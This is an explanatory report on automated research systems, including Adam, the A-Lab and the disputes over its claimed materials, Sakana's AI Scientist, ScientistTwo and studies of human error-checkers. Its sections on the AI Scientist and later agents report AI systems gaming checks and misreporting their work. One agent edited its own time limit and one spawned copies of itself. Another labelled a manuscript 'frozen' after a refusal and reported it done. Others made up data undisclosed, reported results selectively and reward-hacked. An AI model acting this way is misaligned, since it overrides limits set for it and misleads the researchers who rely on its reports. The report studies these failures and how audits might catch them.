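A growth difference shows that losing a gene matters, but the gene may matter for a different reason than the one proposed. The team therefore tested the lysine enzyme directly. They purified the proteins that the three genes produce, and all three proteins carried out the reaction in a test tube. They also deleted the genes two at a time. Deleting one of the pairs killed the yeast, and the results for all three pairs fitted Adam's conclusions. These tests gave much stronger evidence than growth curves, but they covered only three of the 20 hypotheses.

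The team also read the scientific literature on all 20 genes. Six of the hypotheses already had good evidence, so those enzymes weren't orphans. Adam had treated them as orphans because its database, which the team had frozen in October 2006, was incomplete. The team reported these six as a test of Adam's method, not as discoveries.

The reading also turned up one probable mistake. Adam had concluded that the gene BCY1 codes for the enzyme glutaminase. The evidence looked excellent because all 11 metabolites Adam tested affected the growth of the strain without BCY1. But biologists already knew that BCY1 helps to regulate other enzymes, which might by itself explain the growth differences. Adam's model left out regulation, so the software could not consider this explanation, and repeating the experiment would only have made its conclusion look more certain.

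Adam's records made its conclusions unusually easy to check. The software described every step in a formal language that other programs can search. These descriptions are nested ten levels deep. For example, a single yeast culture is part of a test, which is part of a trial of one metabolite, which is part of the study of one gene. The record has more than 10,000 of these units and links 6.6 million measurements to the hypotheses they were meant to test. Ding and colleagues describe claims from this family of robots as auditable by construction. But the record could not have exposed the BCY1 mistake, because it did not contain the knowledge that Adam lacked.

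Adam's builders also considered the objection that its discoveries were already implicit in what people had given it. They accepted that the new knowledge was modest, but the genes for the lysine enzyme had puzzled biologists for about 50 years. Adam's successor, Eve, used the approach to look for new uses for existing drugs.

### From a database entry to a powder

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes powders such as oxides and phosphates. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) presented it in the Nature paper *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days, which Chemistry World gives as a success rate of 71%. After a dispute about the results, the team corrected the numbers and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials".

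People decided what kind of target to look for, and software searched for it in the Materials Project, a database that includes many materials known only from calculations. The team wanted compounds that were predicted to be stable or very nearly stable and that did not appear in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which has about 200,000 entries for known materials. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, as well as any composition listed in a standard handbook or in a large collection of published recipes. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 would survive contact with air. The final list contained compounds whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

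A machine-learning model trained on 33,343 published recipes proposed up to five recipes for each target, on the assumption that similar compounds form from similar ingredients. For a magnesium nickel phosphate, it started from a recipe for barium magnesium phosphate and replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. A second model suggested the temperature. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and placed it in an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan.

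The A-Lab counted a recipe as successful if the target made up more than half of the product. Otherwise, a planning algorithm used earlier results to choose another recipe. The first recipes for a calcium iron phosphate, for example, produced two intermediate compounds that had little tendency to react further. The algorithm looked for ingredients that would avoid them, and the yield eventually reached 75%. Recipes from the model trained on the literature account for 30 of the 36 successes in the corrected paper.

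### How software reads an X-ray pattern

The A-Lab identified its products by *X-ray diffraction*. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, and the instrument records a peak at each one. The peaks' positions depend mainly on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. If the powder contains several compounds, or *phases*, their peaks overlap.

A neural network first proposed which phases were present. A second program checked the proposal by *Rietveld refinement*, which means calculating the pattern that the phases should produce and adjusting details such as the atomic spacing until it matches the measured pattern as closely as possible. The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is

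Rwp = √[ Σ wᵢ(oᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢoᵢ² ]

where oᵢ is the measured intensity at angle i, cᵢ is the calculated intensity, and wᵢ gives more weight to the more precise measurements. A low Rwp means a close fit.

In a supplement to the paper, Szymanski and colleagues explain that they trained the refinement program on eight patterns from samples of a single compound, a lithium manganese oxide, and rewarded it for lowering Rwp in few steps. In a test on three mixtures of two other compounds, the program estimated the proportions reasonably well. The A-Lab then used it on targets that together contained 33 different elements, and many of these targets had far more complicated structures.

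### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University were among the chemists who questioned the A-Lab's results soon after publication. They and their co-authors reviewed all 43 compounds that the A-Lab team claimed at the time, including two made with human help, and concluded that none was new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*).

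The A-Lab had classified 36 of the 43 as full successes and the other seven as partial ones, with yields below 50%. Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of error among the 36, and many of these compounds had more than one.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data too badly to support the claim | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
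| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound is already known | 3 |

Only the calcium iron phosphate was free of all four. Mineralogists described a natural form of it in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper, so even that compound was no longer new.

One of the bad fits was for a barium zirconium tin oxide, where the A-Lab's calculated pattern left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with two leftover ingredients and two known compounds. A single number for the overall mismatch is a poor guide to errors like this. Missing a peak completely may raise the number no more than getting the shapes of several peaks slightly wrong, but a missing peak could mean the whole identification is mistaken.

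Leeman and colleagues objected more broadly that the A-Lab looked for evidence that it had made the target without properly testing whether known materials could explain the same data. Because there are so many known compounds, a reasonable match to a new one proves little until someone has checked whether known ones also fit the data.

### Magnesium, nickel and titanium

The most common error involved *disorder*. In a disordered crystal, two kinds of atom share the same set of positions more or less at random, instead of each having its own. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because the standard calculations can't handle a position that is half magnesium and half nickel. A disordered compound that chemists have known for decades can therefore have an ordered counterpart in the database that seems never to have been made.

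One of the A-Lab's targets, MgTi₂NiO₆, has the same elements in the same proportions as Mg₀.₅Ni₀.₅TiO₃, a compound that chemists had described in 2005. The known compound has the same structure as the mineral ilmenite, with magnesium and nickel scattered at random over one set of positions. In the predicted compound, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, and only this ordering would have made the A-Lab's material new.

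That order adds no peaks to the X-ray pattern of the known compound and only slightly changes the heights of the existing ones. A powder of the known compound would therefore match the predicted pattern well, and the A-Lab could report success without having made anything new.

Leeman and colleagues fitted the A-Lab's data with the known compound and about 2% nickel oxide, and got a satisfactory match. They preferred this explanation because it needed no unknown material. Distinguishing the two explanations would have required very careful measurements of the peak heights and a direct comparison of both models, which the A-Lab paper did not include. Leeman's group did not rule out that a different recipe could produce the ordered version.

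For some other products, X-rays could have settled the question. The ordered form of a zinc nickel antimony oxide should produce a strong peak at 17.9 degrees, but the data showed none. The distinguishing peak for a magnesium copper vanadium oxide would have been at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10. Five more of the claimed compounds were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

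The critics traced their data from the published graphs and did not claim that their own fits were definitive. They made a stronger case that the evidence for new materials was inadequate than they did for what each powder contained. That was enough to undermine the paper's central claim, because a team that announces a new material has to rule out the known ones.

### The reply and the correction

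Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, at first defended the work. VentureBeat reports that he offered further evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients, but conceded that a person could do a better refinement. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The group also argued that the A-Lab was a quick way to prove that a substance can be made, before human chemists take over. Leeman and colleagues also rejected this argument, because they thought the data did not prove that most of the predicted substances had been made.

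In 2026 Nature published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data. They also refitted the original X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. It upheld 36 of the remaining 40 successes and was inconclusive on the other four. The corrected total is 36 out of 57 targets, or 63%. These 36 are not the same set as the 36 full successes that Leeman and colleagues examined.

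The two sides still seem to disagree widely, but much of their disagreement is about what counts as success. The corrected paper accepts a partially disordered version of the target if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure. A powder of the known magnesium nickel titanate can meet that standard, but it fails the critics' standard because the order of the atoms is what would have made the material new. Properties such as magnetism and conductivity can also depend on that order, so a prediction about the ordered material may not hold for the disordered one.

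The two sides disagree about some of the facts, especially for the samples with bad fits. On these, the team's new analysis has the advantage of using the original measurements, and it compared each target with known phases, as the critics had asked. But it does not support the original claim of novelty. The revised supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets, including the 2005 paper on magnesium nickel titanate.

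### Which control point failed

The A-Lab's problems began with its targets, which people chose from a database that contained no disordered structures. Absence from a second database was also a weak test of whether a compound was new. But a bad target does not have to lead to a false discovery. After the A-Lab failed to make ytterbium molybdate, for instance, the team found an error in the calculation that had predicted it to be stable. If the A-Lab had identified its products reliably, more of its doubtful targets would have led to useful failures like this one.

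The 50% threshold was also low. Chemists who announce a new material normally aim for a nearly pure sample, partly because it is hard to measure the composition of one compound in a mixture. But a stricter threshold would not have helped with magnesium nickel titanate, since the critics' fit suggests that the powder was about 98% pure but was the wrong compound. A threshold also cannot protect against a misidentified mixture, because the software applies the threshold to its own estimate of what the mixture contains.

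The main failure was therefore in verifying results, specifically in how the A-Lab and its team analyzed the X-ray patterns. People were partly to blame. When an automated fit was poor and they suspected disorder, they refitted the data with a disordered version of the target and still counted the result as a success, even though they now had a strong hint that the product was a known material. The critics note that in most of these cases the disordered version was already in the structure database.

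Errors in reading the instrument could also affect later experiments. The A-Lab kept a list of the reactions it had observed and used it to choose new recipes. That list includes a reaction that produces the disputed barium zirconium tin oxide. If the critics are right about that powder, the laboratory recorded a reaction that had not taken place and could have relied on it later.

Outsiders could notice the problem because the team had published its X-ray patterns. But the work was already in print, so they could not stop it, and it took more than two years to correct results the A-Lab had produced in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people have to do the analysis, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one. Better software would reduce the analysis left to people, but it could not have identified the magnesium nickel titanate with confidence from an ordinary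 scan. Someone also had to recognise that the scan could not support the claim.

Adam's team also had a database that listed known things as unknown. They looked for earlier reports before announcing their discoveries, and they tested three of the hypotheses with a different kind of experiment. The A-Lab team checked its results mostly by refitting the same X-ray data. Refitting can reveal a mistake in the first fit, but it can't add information that the instrument didn't record.

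### Self-driving laboratories in 2025 and 2026

The A-Lab still operates, and people now describe its results more carefully. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) credits it with dozens of compounds, "some of which may be new to science."

Disorder has continued to cause false discoveries. MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates candidate materials, proposed a tantalum chromium oxide, which researchers then made. A later crystallographic analysis found that the product was a disordered compound that chemists had first described in 1971, and that it was in MatterGen's training data. The question of who decides that a finding is new also came up in biology, in a dispute over whether an enzyme system reported by Anthropic's AI model Claude was new.

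To make confirming a product more reliable, the corrected A-Lab paper recommends software that copes better with impurities, along with electron microscopy and mass spectrometry, which can provide information that powder diffraction misses. Leeman and colleagues want laboratories to measure composition as well as structure, and suggest growing small single crystals, which give much clearer diffraction data than a powder. For an ordered material, they would also require evidence of the order itself. Each of these steps takes extra work, and a single crystal can be difficult to grow.

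Laboratories that optimise a property have an easier task. A robotic battery laboratory can measure how well a sample conducts ions without knowing exactly what it is. The sample's identity matters only for explaining the result or claiming to have found a new material.

Independent confirmation is still rare among automated research systems. Ding and colleagues examined nine that could run a closed loop, most of them in computing. Seven only repeated a process mechanically, and an eighth had no outside check on its developers' claims. Only the ninth, CAMEO, had external validation inside its loop. CAMEO is a materials-research system from 2020 that did not use language-model agents.

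*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that several AI scientists have produced findings that laboratory experiments later confirmed. But evidence that these systems can use the results to revise their hypotheses and test them again is often anecdotal. Each experiment is slow and expensive and may give only a partial answer. Fang and colleagues propose that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, much as Adam's software did in 2009.

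## The AI Scientist, which chose, ran and reviewed its own studies

Adam and the A-Lab worked on problems that people had set. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, comes up with its own research questions, runs the studies, writes the papers and reviews them. It works on machine learning, where every experiment is a computer program, so it needs no robots.

The first version of the AI Scientist dates from August 2024 and the second from April 2025, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) described the system in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in Nature.

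### From a topic to a paper

A person names a subfield of machine learning. The system then goes through these steps:

1. Propose research ideas, each with a title, a reason to pursue it and a plan for testing it.
2. Search Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, and discard ideas that are too close to published work.
3. Write the code, run the experiments and try to fix whatever crashes.
4. Plot the results and take notes on them, as in a laboratory journal.
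5. Fill in a blank conference template section by section, and search the literature over 20 rounds for work to cite.
6. Review the finished paper.

In the older, template-based version, a person also supplies working code, such as a program that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The system proposes variations on this code, rates its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, and runs up to five experiments in a row.

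The open-ended version drafts proposals that look like paper abstracts, then writes its own code from scratch in four stages. It gets a basic version working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and does *ablation studies*, which remove or change one component at a time to see what each contributes. In each stage it tries many versions of the code in parallel. A language model picks the most promising one, and the next stage builds on it.

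Without the template, people also have less say over what counts as success. Template code comes with a standard task and a way to measure performance on it, but the open-ended version can choose or build its own. In one run, it studied how to stop image classifiers from relying on misleading clues. It made a set of handwritten digits with misleading colours and tested its idea on them.

The template-based version is prompted to act like an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish a significant paper. A paper can be publishable without reporting a true and useful finding, and the novelty search is one of the few checks against this, but it can fail. In an independent evaluation cited by the newsletter codepointer in *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, The AI Scientist treated micro-batching, a well-known training technique, as new. The second version is prompted to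 search the literature at least once before it settles on an idea, but one search can easily miss an old idea that goes by another name.

### An automated reviewer that accepts too much

The last step is a review by the Automated Reviewer, a language model that follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It writes five separate reviews of a paper, then acts as the conference's area chair and makes a decision based on all five.

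Lu and colleagues compared the automated reviewer's decisions with those of a real conference. On papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training, its *balanced accuracy* was 66%. This is the average of the share of conference-accepted papers that it accepted and the share of conference-rejected papers that it rejected. Human reviewers also reached 66% in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment on how often reviewers agreed with one another.

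However, the Automated Reviewer was more lenient than the human reviewers. It accepted 52% of the papers that should have been rejected under that comparison, while the human reviewers accepted 17%. It also rejected only 17% of the good papers, compared with 52% for the human reviewers. A lenient reviewer may still be useful for comparing versions of a system, and Lu and colleagues used it this way to find that newer language models and more computing led to better papers. It is much less useful as a final check, because it accepts about half of the papers that a conference would reject. Even a perfect match with conference decisions would show only that a paper is acceptable to reviewers, who seldom rerun the experiments.

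### The workshop test

Lu and colleagues also sent papers to human reviewers. They gave the open-ended version the theme of a 2025 workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. The workshop was about the limits of deep learning, including ideas that had failed. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three papers. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones.

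One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw every AI-generated paper.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, about two of three typical submissions would have been accepted, and one of the system's three was. The team's own researchers judged one of the three papers good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

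People had also chosen which papers to send. They picked the most promising outputs at each stage, then chose the final three for their fit with the theme, their formatting, and whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Nobody edited the papers. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, but along with others and at a higher total cost. But checking that the code does what the paper describes is verifying results, so the workshop tested the system with human help at the third control point.

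The common flaws Lu and colleagues list include underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, experimental errors, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) cites audits that also found coding failures, inconsistent numbers and unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a team reports that three of the four research ideas it tried with its own agents failed, and that the agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures.

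### A time limit that the system tried to change

When Sakana AI announced the first version in 2024, it described a run in which the experiments kept exceeding their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, it wrote a script that kept starting new copies of itself.

In both episodes, the system's job was to get experiments to finish, the limit was in a file it could edit, and editing that file was the most direct way to do the job. Neither episode has to be explained by a wish to escape control. People can therefore rely on a limit only if the system cannot change it, for example because a separate program shuts down the experiment when time runs out. The published system allows two hours for each experiment in the template version and one hour in the open-ended version.

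The same applies to quality checks. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a research agent that was supposed to freeze its manuscript before finishing. In one run, the freezing tool returned a refusal, so the agent changed the label in the manuscript's file to "frozen" and reported that it was done. Another check stopped any run whose paper had fewer than five citations for its claims. An agent could pass by scattering five references through the text, while a short paper with three good ones failed. Moving that check out of the agent's reach would not have helped, because it measured the wrong thing.

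### Four ways for a study to mislead

A reader of a finished paper can't see which experiments the system ran but left out. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for hidden problems of this kind in Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. Agent Laboratory is an open-source system that can run with or without human feedback.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because the researchers controlled the rules and the data, they could set up a separate experiment for each kind of failure.

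A researcher can make a method look good by testing it on easy benchmarks. Luo and colleagues asked the systems to choose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. They gave the datasets random names, shuffled their order, and listed a best previous score for each, which was higher for the easier datasets.

Agent Laboratory mostly chose datasets without regard to difficulty, taking the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist chose easy datasets more often when it could see the previous scores. Datasets from the easiest of five levels made up 47.1% of its choices when it could see the scores, compared with 18.0% when it could not.

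Machine-learning researchers train a program on one set of examples and test it on another. If test examples leak into training, the score reflects memory instead of skill. To detect this data leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only about 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher score would suggest leakage.

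Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes changed the dataset they were given. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did one or the other in two runs and, according to its logs, made up data because it would be faster to work with. Neither of those two papers mentioned the change, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes left it out too. Someone who read only one of the papers that left it out would have thought the score was for the original test.

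**Metric misuse.** Researchers can also choose whichever measure flatters their method. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable ones. Shape-weighted accuracy is

SWA = Σ sᵢ × cᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i, and cᵢ is 1 if the program labels that row correctly and 0 if it does not. Colour-weighted accuracy counts colours instead. By reversing labels only on rows with many shapes or many colours, Luo and colleagues could push down either measure and see whether the systems then reported the other one.

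They found no sign that the systems did this deliberately. Agent Laboratory's choice of measure depended on the order of the instructions. When shape-weighted accuracy came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when the other measure would have looked better. The AI Scientist usually reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used measures that nobody had asked for.

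**Selective reporting.** The most serious result concerned which experiments the systems chose to carry forward. Suppose 20 programs guess at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each should score about 50%, but the luckiest will typically score about 53%. A paper that reports only that score makes a lucky result look like an improvement over guessing.

Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate studies, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data, the data researchers use to develop a method. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A selection step that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

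Agent Laboratory chose the top candidate in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist chose it in 31.5%, down from 82.0%, and chose the bottom candidate in 49.0%, up from zero. Both systems clearly used test results to decide what to report. They could do this because the developers showed the test scores to the selection step, and the developers could prevent it by withholding the scores until the end.

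These experiments covered only two systems, both older than the current generation of models. They tested how the systems respond to deliberately awkward data, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary automated papers are wrong. A May 2026 news report, reposted by Library Learning Space, says the problems took a lot of sleuthing to track down.

### What an auditor needs to see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether another AI could find these failures. For each type, they assembled 200 projects, half with the failure and half without. Where the systems had not produced enough failures, the researchers planted more in the code and changed the logs to match. They told a language model specifically what to look for and gave it first only the paper, then the logs and code as well.

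| Failure | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code helped a great deal, but the auditor still raised many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a failure, an auditor with these overall rates would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 sound projects. People would have to check nearly 350 warnings, most of them wrong, and would still miss the other 22 flawed projects. Better models should improve these figures, but they still won't be able to find what the logs leave out.

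Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Many developers don't publish enough for that. In their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 runnable research systems release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces (records of what the program did) needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% report any method for checking that an idea is new.

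Ding and colleagues caution that these figures show a direction more than an exact rate. Two people classified the systems, and they agreed less often on autonomy, novelty checks and how systems select results than on which files had been released, so the counts for code and traces are the most reliable. The finding that no language-model system has an externally validated check inside its loop is weaker, because it depends partly on which systems count as having a closed loop.

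### ScientistTwo and its perfect audit

Two stronger systems appeared soon after the survey. One is ScientistTwo, which comes mainly from Google Cloud (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, *ScientistTwo*, 2026). A person supplies a problem, and agents do the rest. At most stages, a critic agent decides whether to accept the work, send it back for improvement or drop it.

Nam and colleagues tested it on 107 problems from papers that leading conferences had accepted. It beat the published method on 86 of them, with a median gain of 7.7%. The average gain was 25.2% because a few improvements were very large. Producing a paper took about two and a half days and cost $3,765. Nine human reviewers compared 33 of its papers with accepted papers written by people, and on average rated the two groups equal overall.

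An automated reviewing agent called ScholarPeer criticises each draft, and ScientistTwo runs further experiments and revises the draft until the score is high enough or the rounds run out. A second automated reviewer, from Stanford, had no part in development and served as a held-out test. The two reviewers' acceptance rates on 49 papers were as follows:

| Rounds of review and revision | ScholarPeer, used during revision | Stanford reviewer, held out |
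|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 93.9% | 69.4% |

The first round raised both rates, so the extra experiments and revisions probably made the papers better, or at least more persuasive. The second round raised ScholarPeer's rate but lowered the Stanford reviewer's. That drop amounts to two papers, too few to show that quality fell. But anyone who saw only ScholarPeer's rate would have thought the second round brought another large improvement.

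ScientistTwo also has to pass an integrity audit. The audit reruns the code to see whether it gives the reported scores, looks for broken rules and reward hacking, checks that the references exist, and compares the described method with the code. Meng and Pfister (2026) introduced the audit in *Science One Framework*, and both worked on ScientistTwo. On its page about *Scientist One*, an earlier system, Google reports that the audit covered 60 papers from four systems and found at least one failure in every rival system.

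In an early version of ScientistTwo, all 50 papers had reproducible scores, but one paper's code contained reward hacking, 11 papers described a method that did not match their code, and 19 of the 1,840 references failed the check for invented sources. Nam and colleagues then added agents to deal with these three problems. They discarded the paper with reward hacking, and the remaining 49 passed every check.

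These are real improvements, and a mismatch between paper and code in more than a fifth of papers was a serious problem. But Nam and colleagues built the new agents to fix exactly the problems the audit measures, so the perfect result is little evidence about other kinds of error. None of the four checks directly measures how many methods the system tried before it found a winner. ScientistTwo tests ideas on the full benchmark, keeps revising the promising ones, and selects the best for the paper. Unless it holds back some data from this selection, it could repeat the selective reporting that Luo and colleagues found.

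An undetected error could also spread to later studies. In one series of three studies, ScientistTwo started the second and third from the new method it had developed in the study before, and reported gains of 10.9%, 9.6% and 8.2%. If the first gain had come from a lucky choice or a faulty test, the later studies would have built on a false result.

### The Agentic Scientist and what people still corrected

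Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist, described in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), makes selective reporting harder. The system can turn a person's short research brief into a full task, including the starting program and the evaluator. It writes one evaluator to guide the search and another for the final test, and a separate agent checks that the two use different data. The systems that Luo and colleagues tested lacked this separation, although agents now write both evaluators.

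Before each experiment, one agent writes down the hypothesis, the plan and a list of requirements, and another runs the experiment. The work must meet the requirements to complete the assignment, even if it scores highly. Once the system has drafted a paper, an audit agent checks a read-only copy of the files for numbers and conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

A development version helped write a paper for ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. People chose the topic, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation (the usual method, which passes errors backwards through the network). They also set the objective and the first requirements. One requirement banned any hidden use of backpropagation, which could have raised the score while defeating the purpose of the study.

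People then checked the code, figures and references and found many errors. According to the draft, the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one, but their results were about equal. Several citations did not support the sentences they were attached to, and the original work on the training method was not cited. The researchers added 664 words and removed 405 before submitting the paper, which was about 3,800 words long. The conference accepted it for a talk after one strong and one weak recommendation to accept, and one weak recommendation to reject.

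The later audit agent is meant to catch overclaims like this one, and may well do so. The missing reference is harder to catch, because it was available only on an archived web page and someone had to know it belonged in the paper. Lange and colleagues also used an automated reviewer to score papers from 70 fully automated runs. They call its score a proxy for how good a paper seems to reviewers, and say it does not establish that the science is correct.

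### Whether the builder's own audit restores control

A built-in audit leaves people with fewer errors to find and can produce the records they need to find the rest. But the team that builds the system also decides what the audit looks for, how strict it is and what happens when a paper fails. If the agents repair or discard failed papers without reporting them, people may never learn how often papers fail. The reward-hacking case in ScientistTwo is public only because Nam and colleagues reported what happened without the filter.

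The auditor may also share the weaknesses of the system it audits. In ScientistTwo, the same kind of coding agent writes the experiments and later checks the code against the paper. *Research-Native by Construction* cites a study of more than 25,000 runs by scientific agents, which found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records. The choice of language model explained 41.4% of the variation in outcomes, while the software around it explained only 1.5%. If that holds for auditing too, giving the same model a new role will do little to correct its weaknesses.

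An outside audit avoids some of these problems. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a method for inspecting the code behind an agent-written paper, rerunning parts of the work and comparing the results with the paper's claims. A journal or funder could use such a method without relying on the builder's judgement, if the builder hands over the files. The journal or funder could also keep some checks secret so that builders can't tune their systems to pass them.

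Another approach gives the audit agent to the scientist who has to answer for the work. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an interface where a researcher can question an agent about the logs and code behind a claim. In a test with 50 claims from each of three systems, auditing was more accurate for DiscoveryAgent's records than for those of the other two. In one case, another system's record contained the evidence, but it was scattered across separate experiments with nothing to connect it.

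## Tests of people as checkers of research

Outside chemists caught the A-Lab's mistakes, and researchers at Sakana AI found many errors in a conference paper that the Agentic Scientist had helped draft. Measuring how often people catch such errors requires giving them work with known errors and counting how many they find.

### An experiment with 103 teams

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, ran a test of this kind on published social science. They recruited 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, for seven one-day events between February and November 2024. They put people at random into teams of about three, taking account of which statistics software each person used and whether they attended in person. They then assigned each team at random to one of three conditions:

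- The 33 human-only teams could not use any AI tool.
- The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked.
- The 35 AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT. They could upload the paper, data and code and run whatever ChatGPT wrote, but they were not supposed to read the files themselves. The organisers relied on their honesty.

Each team received a paper from economics, political science or psychology, along with its data and code. Teams had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for errors, and propose two new statistical tests of whether the findings held up. Every event included two papers with coding errors, such as a faulty merge of two datasets, that the organisers had found earlier and not disclosed. An error was *major* if it could in principle affect the claim under test, and *minor* if it was easy to fix and left the claim intact.

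| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Teams that proposed two good new tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Going by the averages, the human-only teams reported 56 major errors in total, the AI-assisted teams 26 and the AI-led teams eight, counting an error once for each team that found it. The AI-led teams missed more errors in the statistical analysis than the human-only teams did. They also missed more transcription errors, where a number in the paper differs from the one the code produces (a lost minus sign, for example). They mostly failed to notice that anything was wrong, and did not raise significantly more false alarms than the human-only teams.

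The AI-assisted teams are more relevant to oversight because their members could read everything and had a tool to help them. They reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error per team (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7), after adjusting for the event, the team's skills and similar factors. The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

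The researchers had the data, the code, a whole day and instructions to look for mistakes, but their teams missed about 85% of the known errors on average. Based on the regression estimates, human-only teams missed about 78%, AI-assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%, although the difference between the first two could be due to chance.

Experts also struggle with shorter checks. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied the long reports that AI systems write after searching for sources. In a controlled study, unaided PhD-level specialists were only 60.8% accurate when they checked claims.

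### Did the teams rely on ChatGPT too much?

The obvious explanation for the missed major errors is *over-reliance*, which means trusting a tool more than its accuracy justifies. Someone who asks ChatGPT to check the code may read less of it. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that the teams with ChatGPT may have shifted some responsibility onto it, and that good programmers may have tried harder when they had to do the work themselves.

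The evidence for over-reliance is mixed, though. Among the AI-assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT more prompts tended to find more errors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use makes people careless. But there were few teams, and the pattern was not statistically significant. Another possibility is that writing prompts and sorting through the replies took time that the human-only teams spent reading code.

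People's impressions are not reliable evidence of whether AI helps them check research. Brodeur and colleagues held focus groups with 25 participants in April 2025, and members of AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work. In the experiment, those teams took 11 minutes longer on average to reproduce the results, though the difference could be due to chance. A laboratory that asks its staff whether an AI tool makes them better reviewers may get a similarly optimistic answer.

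The experiment also used only 12 papers, and participants became co-authors of the study however well their team did, so they had no special incentive to find every error. Its most important limit is the age of the models, which were versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

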